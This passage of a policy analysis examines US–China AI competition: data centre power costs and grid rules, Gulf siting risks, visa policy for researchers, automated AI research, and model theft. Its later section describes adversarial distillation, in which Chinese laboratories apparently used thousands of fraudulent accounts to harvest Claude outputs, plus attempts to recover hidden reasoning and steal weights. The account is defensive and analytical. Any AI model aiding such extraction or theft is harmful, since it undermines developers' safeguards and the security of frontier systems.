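Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm New Street Research that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the electricity costs. That would be about $4.9 billion a year. At that rate, equipment that lasts four years would cost about $20 billion to buy. Bank of America estimates that buildings, cooling and electrical systems make up a fifth of total investment, which would be another $5 billion. Spread over 15 years, that adds about $0.3 billion a year.

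| Yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre | Power at $80 per MWh | Power at $160 per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Chips and servers | $4.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical systems | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $5.9 billion | $6.6 billion |

Doubling the price of power raises the total by only about 12%. An AI company with eager customers could absorb such an increase, though a steelmaker or a household would struggle with it. Ostrovsky therefore expects that the United States will probably manage to supply the power. The country also met faster growth in electricity demand in past decades than experts now predict (Axios, 2026), though one consultant cautions that demand was then growing from a much smaller base.

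Paying more doesn't always help, since a company that offers double for a turbine may only take it from another buyer. But a data centre can also make itself easier to connect by using less power at peak times. Grids have to cover the few hours of the year when demand is highest, so they have unused capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky says the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times to cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours a year. A CFR article on a Duke University study puts the potential at roughly 100 gigawatts without new power plants or lines.

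CSIS's claim that there is no spare capacity is probably about peak demand, so these figures don't necessarily contradict it. They suggest, though, that the shortage is partly due to data centres insisting on uninterrupted power. But interrupting a training run on expensive chips is technically difficult, and Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy.

### China's surplus

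Electricity is much less useful to Chinese AI companies while they are short of chips. Epoch AI's worldwide estimates of 30 gigawatts and 15 million H100-equivalents imply about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk attributed to China in spring 2026 would need less than 6 gigawatts. Even if Chinese chips used twice as much power for the same work, they would need only about 11 gigawatts. The coal and gas plants that China connected in 2024 could supply 54 gigawatts.

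Most of China's advantage in electricity makes no difference to AI yet, which fits reports of idle Chinese data centres. Cheap, plentiful power does help a little, because it lets companies use inefficient chips that would be too expensive to run elsewhere. The advantage would matter much more if China got the chips that Buchanan and Collins say it is preparing for.

### Who can speed up the queue

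The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale power sales. States decide where power plants may go and what households pay. Large data centres affect all of these, so neither level of government can settle the matter alone.

In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to consider rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the grid, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. It wanted faster studies, fair sharing of grid costs, clearer terms for on-site generation, and services for users willing to reduce their power use. But Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that the orders didn't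 themselves change any operator's rules.

The hardest case is PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, including northern Virginia. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 gigawatts of that coming from data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). It holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to having their plants available in a future year. In July 2026, the auction for 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs for a reliable supply, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026).

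PJM wanted new large users to bring matching new generation or accept being cut off first in an emergency. FERC rejected most of this plan on 9 October because it intruded on state powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). One FERC commissioner agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said state regulators had to make that rule (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

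FERC has been more willing to let users limit their demand voluntarily. It told PJM to offer new services to data centres that agree to limit what they take from the grid and either sit beside a power plant or have their own generation. According to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026), many of the rates and terms were still undecided in June.

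Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed in November to study new users and new power plants together in a one-year process. PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so the first results would come around the end of 2028. Even if the reform works as planned, it will come too late for the data centres that Anthropic said the country would need by then.

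### Shortage or refusal

Equipment shortages and refusals to allow construction can delay a project equally, but they need different remedies. If a manufacturer has no turbines to sell until 2029, faster permitting won't produce any. If a county rejects a data centre beside a power line with spare capacity, the obstacle is political. The interconnection queue is partly a physical problem, because overloaded lines can cause blackouts, and partly a political one, because governments and grid operators could have reformed the slow connection studies years ago.

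PJM's 6,831-megawatt gap is a real shortage, though regulation contributed to it. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, blames regulation for high prices more generally: "Demand didn't fail. Supply was boxed in." The article says opposition to data centres presents a national policy failure as local self-defence. It seems right about some rules but too dismissive of people who live near data centres. In Memphis, xAI reportedly installed turbines without pollution controls, and researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

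The state bills to stop new data centres are the clearest cases of refusal, but even a temporary ban can seriously harm a developer. Delaying a 100-megawatt project by a year would cost more than $500 million, on the Carnegie estimate. A company could therefore offer neighbours $100 million to avoid that delay, or $10,000 per household in a town of 10,000 households, and still save money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments offer faster approval to projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or commit to paying taxes. People who object to noise, pollution or AI itself may still refuse, as they are entitled to do.

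### Household bills

Data centres can push household bills up or down. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so grid costs are $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 million megawatt-hours without needing new lines, the figure falls to $83. If the utility has to spend an extra $300 million a year to connect the data centre and spreads that cost over all customers, the figure rises to $108. Households are protected only if regulators make the data centre pay the cost of connecting it.

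The evidence is mixed on whether data centres raise electricity prices. Ostrovsky reports that states with many data centres, such as Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But Fortune reported in August 2025 that bills in Ohio had risen by at least $15 a month. In PJM's region, wholesale prices in the first quarter of 2026 were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame PJM's forecasts instead. Texas relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its increase was much smaller despite strong demand from data centres.

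PJM also wants to buy up to 6,831 megawatts of new capacity in a one-off procurement, at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, customers would pay about $1.4 billion a year for up to 15 years. FERC accepted much of the design in September but suspended the purchase until February 2027, mainly because PJM hadn't shown that it would divide the cost fairly. This is a legitimate reason for delay, and a private company can't settle how to divide the cost by building faster. But it would be a failure of government if officials took years to decide who should pay.

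### Building in the Gulf

A company that can't get power in the United States can build abroad. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the most attractive of the ten countries in the Carnegie model, partly because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. A project there takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, two months less than in the United States, and is worth about 3.5% more over its life. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

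Those figures don't account for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Iran's military threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the UAE. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a six-month delay and somewhat higher costs would make a data centre in the UAE worth 1.7% less than an American one. A longer war would increase the difference to 7.8%. Epoch AI judged in April that a prolonged crisis probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of computing but could slow investment from the Gulf.

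A host government can also tax a data centre, inspect it, require local partners and, in a crisis, shut it down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this power to that of oil producers, and think a country with even a few per cent of the world's AI computing could do real damage by taking it offline. Buchanan and Collins have the same worry about relying on the Gulf.

American companies have leverage too, because the host country depends on them for new chips and updated models. A government that shut down a data centre would lose future investment, though it might accept that loss during a war. Losing a site that trains models would delay the next model, while losing a site that runs them would cut off customers immediately. The Gulf is therefore a poor place for computing that the American armed forces rely on, but a more reasonable one for serving customers in the region.

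A company deciding where to build has little reason to consider the risk to the rest of the United States. But the UAE's financial advantage is small enough that Washington could remove it without a ban. In the Carnegie model, finishing American projects nine months sooner would put the United States first.

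## Researchers and immigration

Companies can install gas turbines if they can't get power from the grid, but they can't issue visas. Buchanan and Collins therefore count foreign talent among the things only the government can provide, and warn that cutting the country off from foreign-born scientists would be "catastrophic". American AI relies heavily on people from abroad, but it is less clear whether tighter immigration rules have hurt frontier laboratories so far, or how soon they would.

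### How many researchers come from abroad

According to the essay, 70% of top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. The figure comes from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which listed the 100 most published researchers at American institutions between 2010 and 2021, the 100 most cited, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines papers and citations. The lists overlapped, so they contained 217 people in total. At least 152 of them (70%) were "foreign-born or foreign-educated". That category would include an American who took one degree abroad, so the share born abroad may be lower. Fifty came from China and 14 from India.

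The figure is also old. Most of these researchers were over 45, and CSET thinks most of the foreign ones arrived before 2010, so the figure shows how well the United States attracted talent a generation ago. Many of these researchers have also never worked at a frontier laboratory.

Buchanan and Collins say that 28 of the 43 leading American AI companies ranked by Forbes (65%) have at least one immigrant co-founder. The share has been steady. *High-Skilled Immigration*, from the Institute for Progress, gives 66% for the 50 American start-ups on Forbes's 2019 list. Buchanan and Collins also say that 70% of students on AI-related graduate courses came from abroad before Trump's second term.

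More recent evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of those working at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. The Chinese share was 38% in 2022, according to Paulson Institute figures in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and roughly 35% in 2025, according to The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*. The samples differ, so the small drop after 2022 may not be real, but about a third of the people doing leading AI research in America took their first degree in China.

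### From student visa to residence

Most foreign researchers arrive as students on an F-1 visa. After graduating, they can work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and graduates in science and engineering can add two more years, according to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes Significant New OPT Fees for F-1 Students* (2026). During that time, an employer usually enters them in the lottery for an H-1B, a work visa that lasts up to six years. Companies share 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, while universities are exempt from the cap. The last step is permanent residence, or a green card. CSET found that Chinese applicants with advanced degrees waited about four years for one, and that Indians whose cases came up in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years. Applicants can't change jobs or accept a promotion while they wait.

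The extra years of OPT matter because they allow more attempts at the lottery. Bloomberg Government's *Workers' H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* cites a projection of 195,000 to 235,000 entries in spring 2026, which implies average odds of roughly 40%. At those odds, a graduate's chance of a visa would rise from 40% with one attempt to 78% (1 − 0.6³) with three.

### The $100,000 fee

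In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they bring in from abroad. The administrative fees had been $1,700 to $4,500, according to Built In's *What Does Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Fee Mean for Workers?*. People who already hold an H-1B are exempt, as are people who switch to one from another visa while in the United States. The homeland security secretary can waive the fee for hires in the national interest.

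The exemption for people already in the country covers most foreign graduates of American universities. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) applied the rules to lottery entries from fiscal year 2024. The fee would have applied to 60% of all entries but only 6.5% of former F-1 students and 16% of Chinese nationals. Doctorate holders made up 1% of the workers subject to the fee and 7.8% of those exempt, so the fee would have applied to only about one in six doctorate holders.

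A second change probably helps AI laboratories. The lottery now gives each candidate one to four entries, with more for offered wages that are high for the occupation and area. In Penn Wharton's simulation, the two changes together raised the share of visas going to people with doctorates from 5.7% to as much as 9.5%.

The government can't currently collect the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal court in Massachusetts struck it down on 8 June 2026 as an unauthorised tax, and an appeals court refused to reinstate it in July, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). In September Trump extended his order for a year, and a judge in California blocked it too. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* reports that officials have begun to approve some applications without payment. But a court in Washington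 ruled for the government in December 2025, so the dispute may go to the Supreme Court.

Two proposed rules would apply to graduates who were exempt from the first fee. One would charge $103,265 for every H-1B under the annual cap, including those for people already in the country, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103k fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). The other, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), would charge a university $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one. For a science graduate who took the usual route of two OPT periods and then an H-1B, the fees would total $203,265 before the green card application.

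The federal government has also restricted the final step, the green card. In autumn 2026 the Labor Department stopped processing applications from eight companies under investigation, including Microsoft, for the certificates that employers need for most green cards (Financial Express, *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection*, 2026). Even a company that can afford the H-1B visa fee can't pay to lift this suspension.

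### Forecasts and results

Buchanan and Collins misstated their source when they wrote that international enrolment at American universities would fall 30–40% in 2025. NAFSA's *Fall 2025 International Student Enrollment Outlook & Economic Impact* (2025) modelled a 30–40% fall in *new* students, which would have cut the total by about 15%. Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* covers the actual results, which come from the Institute of International Education's annual count and its autumn survey of 809 institutions.

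| Change from a year earlier | NAFSA's scenario, autumn 2025 | Count, 2025–26 | Survey, autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New international students | −30% to −40% | −18% | −15% |
| All international students | −15% | −3% | −9% |
| Graduate students | – | −13% | −15% |
| Graduates working under OPT | – | +14% | −6% |

The drop in new students in 2025 was about half what NAFSA had projected. The total held up partly because it includes people on OPT, most of whom had arrived years before. But successive falls of 18% and 15% leave the number of new students about 30% lower than in 2024, which is the low end of the decline NAFSA had projected for a year earlier. The autumn survey is probably a fair guide to the final count. Its estimate of the 2025 fall in new students was 17%, according to IIE's *Four Things To Know About the Fall 2025 Snapshot*, close to the final figure of 18%.

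Most of the decline in foreign students is in master's courses, where numbers fell 22% in 2025–26. The number of foreign doctoral students, who are the most likely to become AI researchers, rose 3%. Federal visa records for October 2026 show another 6% rise, according to Yeni Şafak's *New international student enrollment in US falls 15% this fall* (2026). But a doctorate takes five years or more, so the total can stay high for some time after new enrollment falls. These figures also cover every subject, not just AI.

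Ted Mitchell, president of the American Council on Education, is worried about graduate students who had already enrolled but decided that coming back was too risky, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). He did not say how many students had left partway through.

Companies hired fewer people from abroad. American consulates received 91% fewer H-1B petitions between September 2025 and May 2026 than a year earlier, according to the National Immigration Forum, an advocacy group. Yet employers filed enough petitions to use up the annual cap. Demand exceeds the number of visas, so the large fall in applications changed who got visas more than it changed the total, to the benefit of workers already in the United States.

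In the last quarter of 2025, H-1B filings fell 34% at Amazon and by about half at Meta and Google, according to EMARKETER's *H-1B visa slowdown leaves tech competing for scarcer AI hires*. These companies employ tens of thousands of ordinary engineers, so we can learn little about AI researchers from the totals. *Trump’s $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026) found that some of the most valuable start-ups were hiring more H-1B staff than before the $100,000 fee.

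### Why frontier laboratories may not notice yet

The $100,000 H-1B fee matters much less to a laboratory than to a company hiring programmers on ordinary salaries. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a researcher uses $100,000 worth in 42 working days. Laboratories also need far fewer people than the 85,000 who get a capped H-1B each year, and they can sponsor the best for an O-1, a lottery-free visa for people of extraordinary ability.

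Researchers who have already settled in the United States mostly stay. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had earned undergraduate degrees in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. But those ten include Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later founded Moonshot AI.

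There is little evidence that a lack of talent limits American laboratories now, but there is a stronger case that it could in the 2030s. A student who chose Beijing over Stanford in autumn 2026 would probably finish a doctorate in 2031 or later, and might take another decade to become a leading researcher. An American laboratory can outbid others for an established researcher, but nobody knows which of a thousand applicants will become leading researchers. No company has much reason to pay for all thousand when most will end up working for somebody else. This externality is why high pay at the laboratories doesn't solve the problem. The proposed OPT fees would make the problem worse, because universities would have to pay them at the start of a graduate's career.

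The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) called immigration reform an immediate priority. The commission behind the report included staff of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies have an interest in a larger supply of skilled workers, but the country probably does too.

### China keeps more of its own

In 2019, 29% of NeurIPS authors had earned their first degree in China and 20% in the United States. By 2025, the Chinese share was 51% and the American share 12%, according to The Economist's analysis. More of the Chinese graduates also stay in China. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 37% worked at Chinese institutions in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* puts the share at nearly 70% in 2025.

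More of those who go abroad are returning too. The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS researchers with foreign graduate degrees, 12% had gone back by 2019 and 28% by 2025. This is consistent with the 87 who stayed, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people already established in America, whereas the 2025 figure includes younger researchers with fewer ties there and better jobs available in China. American suspicion also pushes some away. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' links to China.

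Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that people who never left the country are building China's frontier AI. That is true of DeepSeek but not of Moonshot, whose founder studied at Carnegie Mellon. Counts of conference papers may also overstate China's gains, because the leading American laboratories keep much of their best work secret. Researchers who stay in China have far less compute to work with, so China gains less from each of them while the chip shortage lasts.

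### AI systems as researchers

If AI can do the research, the number of researchers matters less. In November, OpenAI reported how often its agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

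Researchers chose to hand over these tasks, so the result doesn't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Someone still has to decide what to delegate, notice failures and take over. But a researcher who can delegate half of the jobs that take an afternoon can do more work, so a laboratory may need fewer junior staff.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) used eight open-ended AI research tasks to test how well AI chooses which experiments to run, a job that had looked safer for people. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute, meaning it needed about 43% as much. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

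This seriously challenges the talent premise because it concerns judgement rather than routine work. People still have a role, since humans set the eight problems and the test didn't measure whether a model can tell which problem deserves a year of a laboratory's compute. Better use of compute would also help the United States, which has the most of it.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before a student who began a doctorate in 2026 would finish. If it succeeds, the fall in student numbers may have little effect on frontier AI, but if it is five years late, the United States will need the people it turned away. Admitting them costs little compared with building a data centre, so the prospect of automation is a weak reason to keep them out.

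### The government's own experts

The government also needs technical staff to help companies and to oversee them. Buchanan and Collins say that the Biden administration hired hundreds of AI experts and that many, including many of the top technical staff, had left or lost their jobs by late 2025. Their essay doesn't count the departures, but the consequences it describes are plausible. An agency without specialists can't give a laboratory useful advice on security procedures, help it vet foreign recruits, or judge whether a developer's safety tests are any good.

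Despite the losses, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 in 2026. But checking every American frontier model before release is a much bigger job than testing one model at a time.

Looser visa rules would do little to ease the shortage of government testers, since most federal jobs are open only to citizens. AI could do some of the testing, but giving 100 government testers as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses would cost about $60 million a year at list prices, assuming 250 working days.

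A laboratory's engineers could teach the armed forces to use its models, but the government needs some experts of its own for oversight. An agency that relies on a developer's engineers to explain a model is badly placed to challenge what they tell it. Private laboratories make it harder for the government to hire experts by paying far more, but the government itself chose to dismiss the ones it had.

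## Theft, copying and the cost of protecting a lead

The American lead can shrink even if companies get all the chips, power and researchers they want, because Chinese developers learn from what American laboratories have already done. This fast following, some of which is theft but much of which is legal, lets them progress more cheaply than the leader did. ChinaTalk compares it to cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind and can keep pace with much less effort.

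| Route | Is it illegal? | How someone might notice | Who can best stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen weights | Yes | Unusual activity on the developer's systems | The company, with state help against foreign intelligence services |
| Stolen methods | Yes, if they are trade secrets | Staff copying files they don't need | The company, with the state prosecuting |
| Distillation | It breaks the developer's terms of use, but its criminal status is unsettled | Suspicious accounts and patterns of questions | The company, which sees the traffic |
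| Published research | No | It is public | The company, by not publishing |
| Departing staff | Only if they take secrets with them | Job moves are usually public | The company through pay, the state through visas |

Blocking distillation could make theft more attractive, because a country that loses one way of acquiring technology can turn to another. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, alongside buying data from commercial vendors.

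### What followers can learn legally

A company can keep its methods secret, but selling a product shows competitors that it can be built, and that knowledge alone helps them a lot. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories soon had reasoning models of their own.

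Followers can also save money by waiting. According to ChinaTalk, frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest training datasets and practice environments, and the suppliers often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply months later.

Researchers who change jobs take their experience with them. They may lawfully use their general skills for a new employer, but not the old employer's documents. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. The federal government can do more than a company to keep foreign researchers in the country, mainly by letting them stay.

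### The Linwei Ding case

Buchanan and Collins cited the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, as evidence that foreign spies were targeting AI companies. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to join thousands of processors into an AI supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a senior job with a Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded his own company.

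A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had acted to benefit the People's Republic of China. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. In his ruling, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

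Judge Chhabria seems to have found the theft hard to characterise. In his August ruling he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort" and gave Ding, the former Google engineer, one day less than a year in prison, about twice the top of the standard range. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

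The Ding case is now weaker evidence of state espionage than it looked when Buchanan and Collins wrote about it, but it is still good evidence that one employee can take a great deal. Ding kept his job until December 2023, seven months after his last upload. A background check when Google hired him in 2019 probably wouldn't have helped, because he began copying files three years later. Google was much better placed than any government agency to notice an engineer moving hundreds of files. The government's job was to investigate and punish, and a sentence of under a year may not deter someone who hopes to build a company on stolen plans.

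### Stolen weights

Prosecutors didn't accuse Ding of taking a model's weights, which would be more valuable. A Chinese developer that stole the best American model, and had enough chips to run it, would save six or seven months of work at the current gap. But the gap would start to reopen when American laboratories released something better, because weights don't show how to build the next model. The exception, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), is a model that could do AI research by itself. The thief could use it to train its successors and might not fall behind again.

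RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

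IFP says well-resourced, state-backed attackers can steal weights today and AI companies can't prevent it, which would put the companies below level 4. This is an expert judgement rather than a test result, though the Institute for Security and Technology took a similar view in 2025. IFP doesn't grade individual laboratories, and companies have obvious reasons not to publish their weaknesses.

In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos, according to ASIS International. Only 40 organisations were supposed to have access at the time. That kind of access lets people use a model but doesn't give them its weights.

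### Distillation

Distillation is an ordinary technique when a developer uses it on its own models or with permission. CNAS (2026) says that developers use it to make smaller versions of their models and that OpenAI offers tools for customers to do the same. The dispute is over adversarial distillation, where a competitor collects a model's answers against the developer's wishes, often through accounts opened under false names.

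Copying American models is valuable because of how companies now train them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This takes a lot of compute because most attempts fail. A follower that trains on the finished solutions can skip much of the search. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. A weak model can therefore learn a lot from a strong one, but a model already close to the frontier probably has less to gain.

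Most of the public evidence of large-scale copying comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not stand out among heavy users. In September Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months, including 151 million from Alibaba. The increase could partly reflect better detection. The White House has also said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data it had obtained illicitly from American laboratories, according to CFR.

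Ahmed notes that several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique and treats the American campaign against it as political. Some American experts also think its importance is exaggerated. Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations, which American researchers recognise. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) saw strong evidence of distillation but called it "far from the only factor" that lets Chinese companies follow so quickly.

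Distillation also helps with some abilities more than others. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that a laboratory gains most where it hasn't yet built its own training process. Coding may be an example. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure came from MiniMax's campaign, which focused on coding agents, and Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding. But computers can check code automatically, which makes coding unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, so Chinese developers might have done well at it without distillation.

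### What copying is worth in months

American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. IFP calculated that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how models have improved with compute in the past. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is the same as the gap that 80,000 Hours reports from dozens of tests.

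Each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months in this calculation. Sixteen is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, and

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute advantage).

American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese laboratories, but their lead of 6.5 months, or two doublings, is only what a fourfold advantage would produce. Distillation therefore helps Chinese laboratories as much as quadrupling their chips would. To add 6.5 months to its lead through hardware alone, the United States would have to increase its compute advantage from 16 times to 64 times.

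The result depends heavily on the compute ratio, and other ways of counting give lower ones. Keeping 3.25 months per doubling and an actual lead of 6.5 months gives these figures:

| Compute advantage | Expected lead | Left for copying to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 1 | 7.5 months | 1.0 month |
| 7 to 1 | 9.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 10 to 1 | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |

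IFP's comparison of laboratories is better for this purpose than the ratios of 5 and 7 to 1, which compare whole countries. But an error in either the ratio or the lead would carry over into the estimate for copying. If American companies are really two months further ahead because they hold back their best models, copying explains 4.5 months instead of 6.5.

IFP's method also assumes that both countries' laboratories use compute equally well. If Chinese engineers get more out of each chip, some of what looks like copying is the result of their own skill. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, citing an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that laboratories with little compute have no advantage in finding better methods, since laboratories with more compute can run more experiments. That seems right on average, though DeepSeek has shown that a shortage of chips can push a good team to use them more efficiently.

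If distillation alone accounts for the whole difference between a 13-month lag and a 6.5-month one, then published research, departing staff, resold datasets and theft contribute nothing. They must contribute something, so either distillation is worth less than 6.5 months or a fully independent China would be more than 13 months behind. ChinaTalk takes the second view, estimating a lag of 13 to 14 months without any fast following. This isn't an independent check, because it starts from IFP's estimate and adds a little for the other routes.

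Another IFP report, on automated AI research, puts the US lead over China at eight months, with ten times as much compute. It cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months. That implies that a tenfold compute advantage would give a 15-month lead without distillation, or about 4.5 months per doubling. The two IFP estimates agree about distillation but differ on how much additional compute extends the lead. Hindustan Times also quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

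Copying of all kinds probably shortens the United States' lead by between a few months and about seven. The top of that range equals the present lead, and even in that case, ending copying completely would barely bring the lead to the lower end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

New defences at Anthropic and OpenAI may soon provide a better test. Both companies now hide their models' full reasoning and have improved their detection of suspicious accounts. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If the defences hold and IFP is right, the next Chinese flagship models should be noticeably further behind. But the November limits on renting chips abroad will affect the same laboratories at the same time, which will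 make it hard to isolate the effect of the defences.

### Why a company might protect its models too little

Much of the harm from a stolen model falls on others, so companies may spend less on security than would be best for the country. But they also have strong selfish reasons to guard their secrets. Investors value a frontier developer largely for abilities that others don't have, and a competitor that copies them can sell something similar for less. Anthropic's measures against distillation may reduce its revenue by 5–7%, according to Hindustan Times. At OpenAI's annual revenue of about $50 billion, the same share would be $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. Few companies would accept such a loss if they were indifferent to copying. Anthropic also cites national security, because Chinese developers were releasing models close to the frontier without safeguards against misuse.

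How closely a company's interest matches the country's depends on who does the copying. When Alibaba distils Claude and sells the result to programmers, Anthropic loses customers, so it has a commercial reason to act. If a Chinese military unit secretly stole Claude's weights to plan cyberattacks, Anthropic might not lose any sales, but the country would lose far more than it does from Alibaba's copying. This could explain why laboratories have moved quickly against distillation but apparently haven't reached the upper security levels. A simpler explanation is that stopping the best state hackers is extremely difficult. Lohn's examples of past breaches include the theft of personnel records from the US government.

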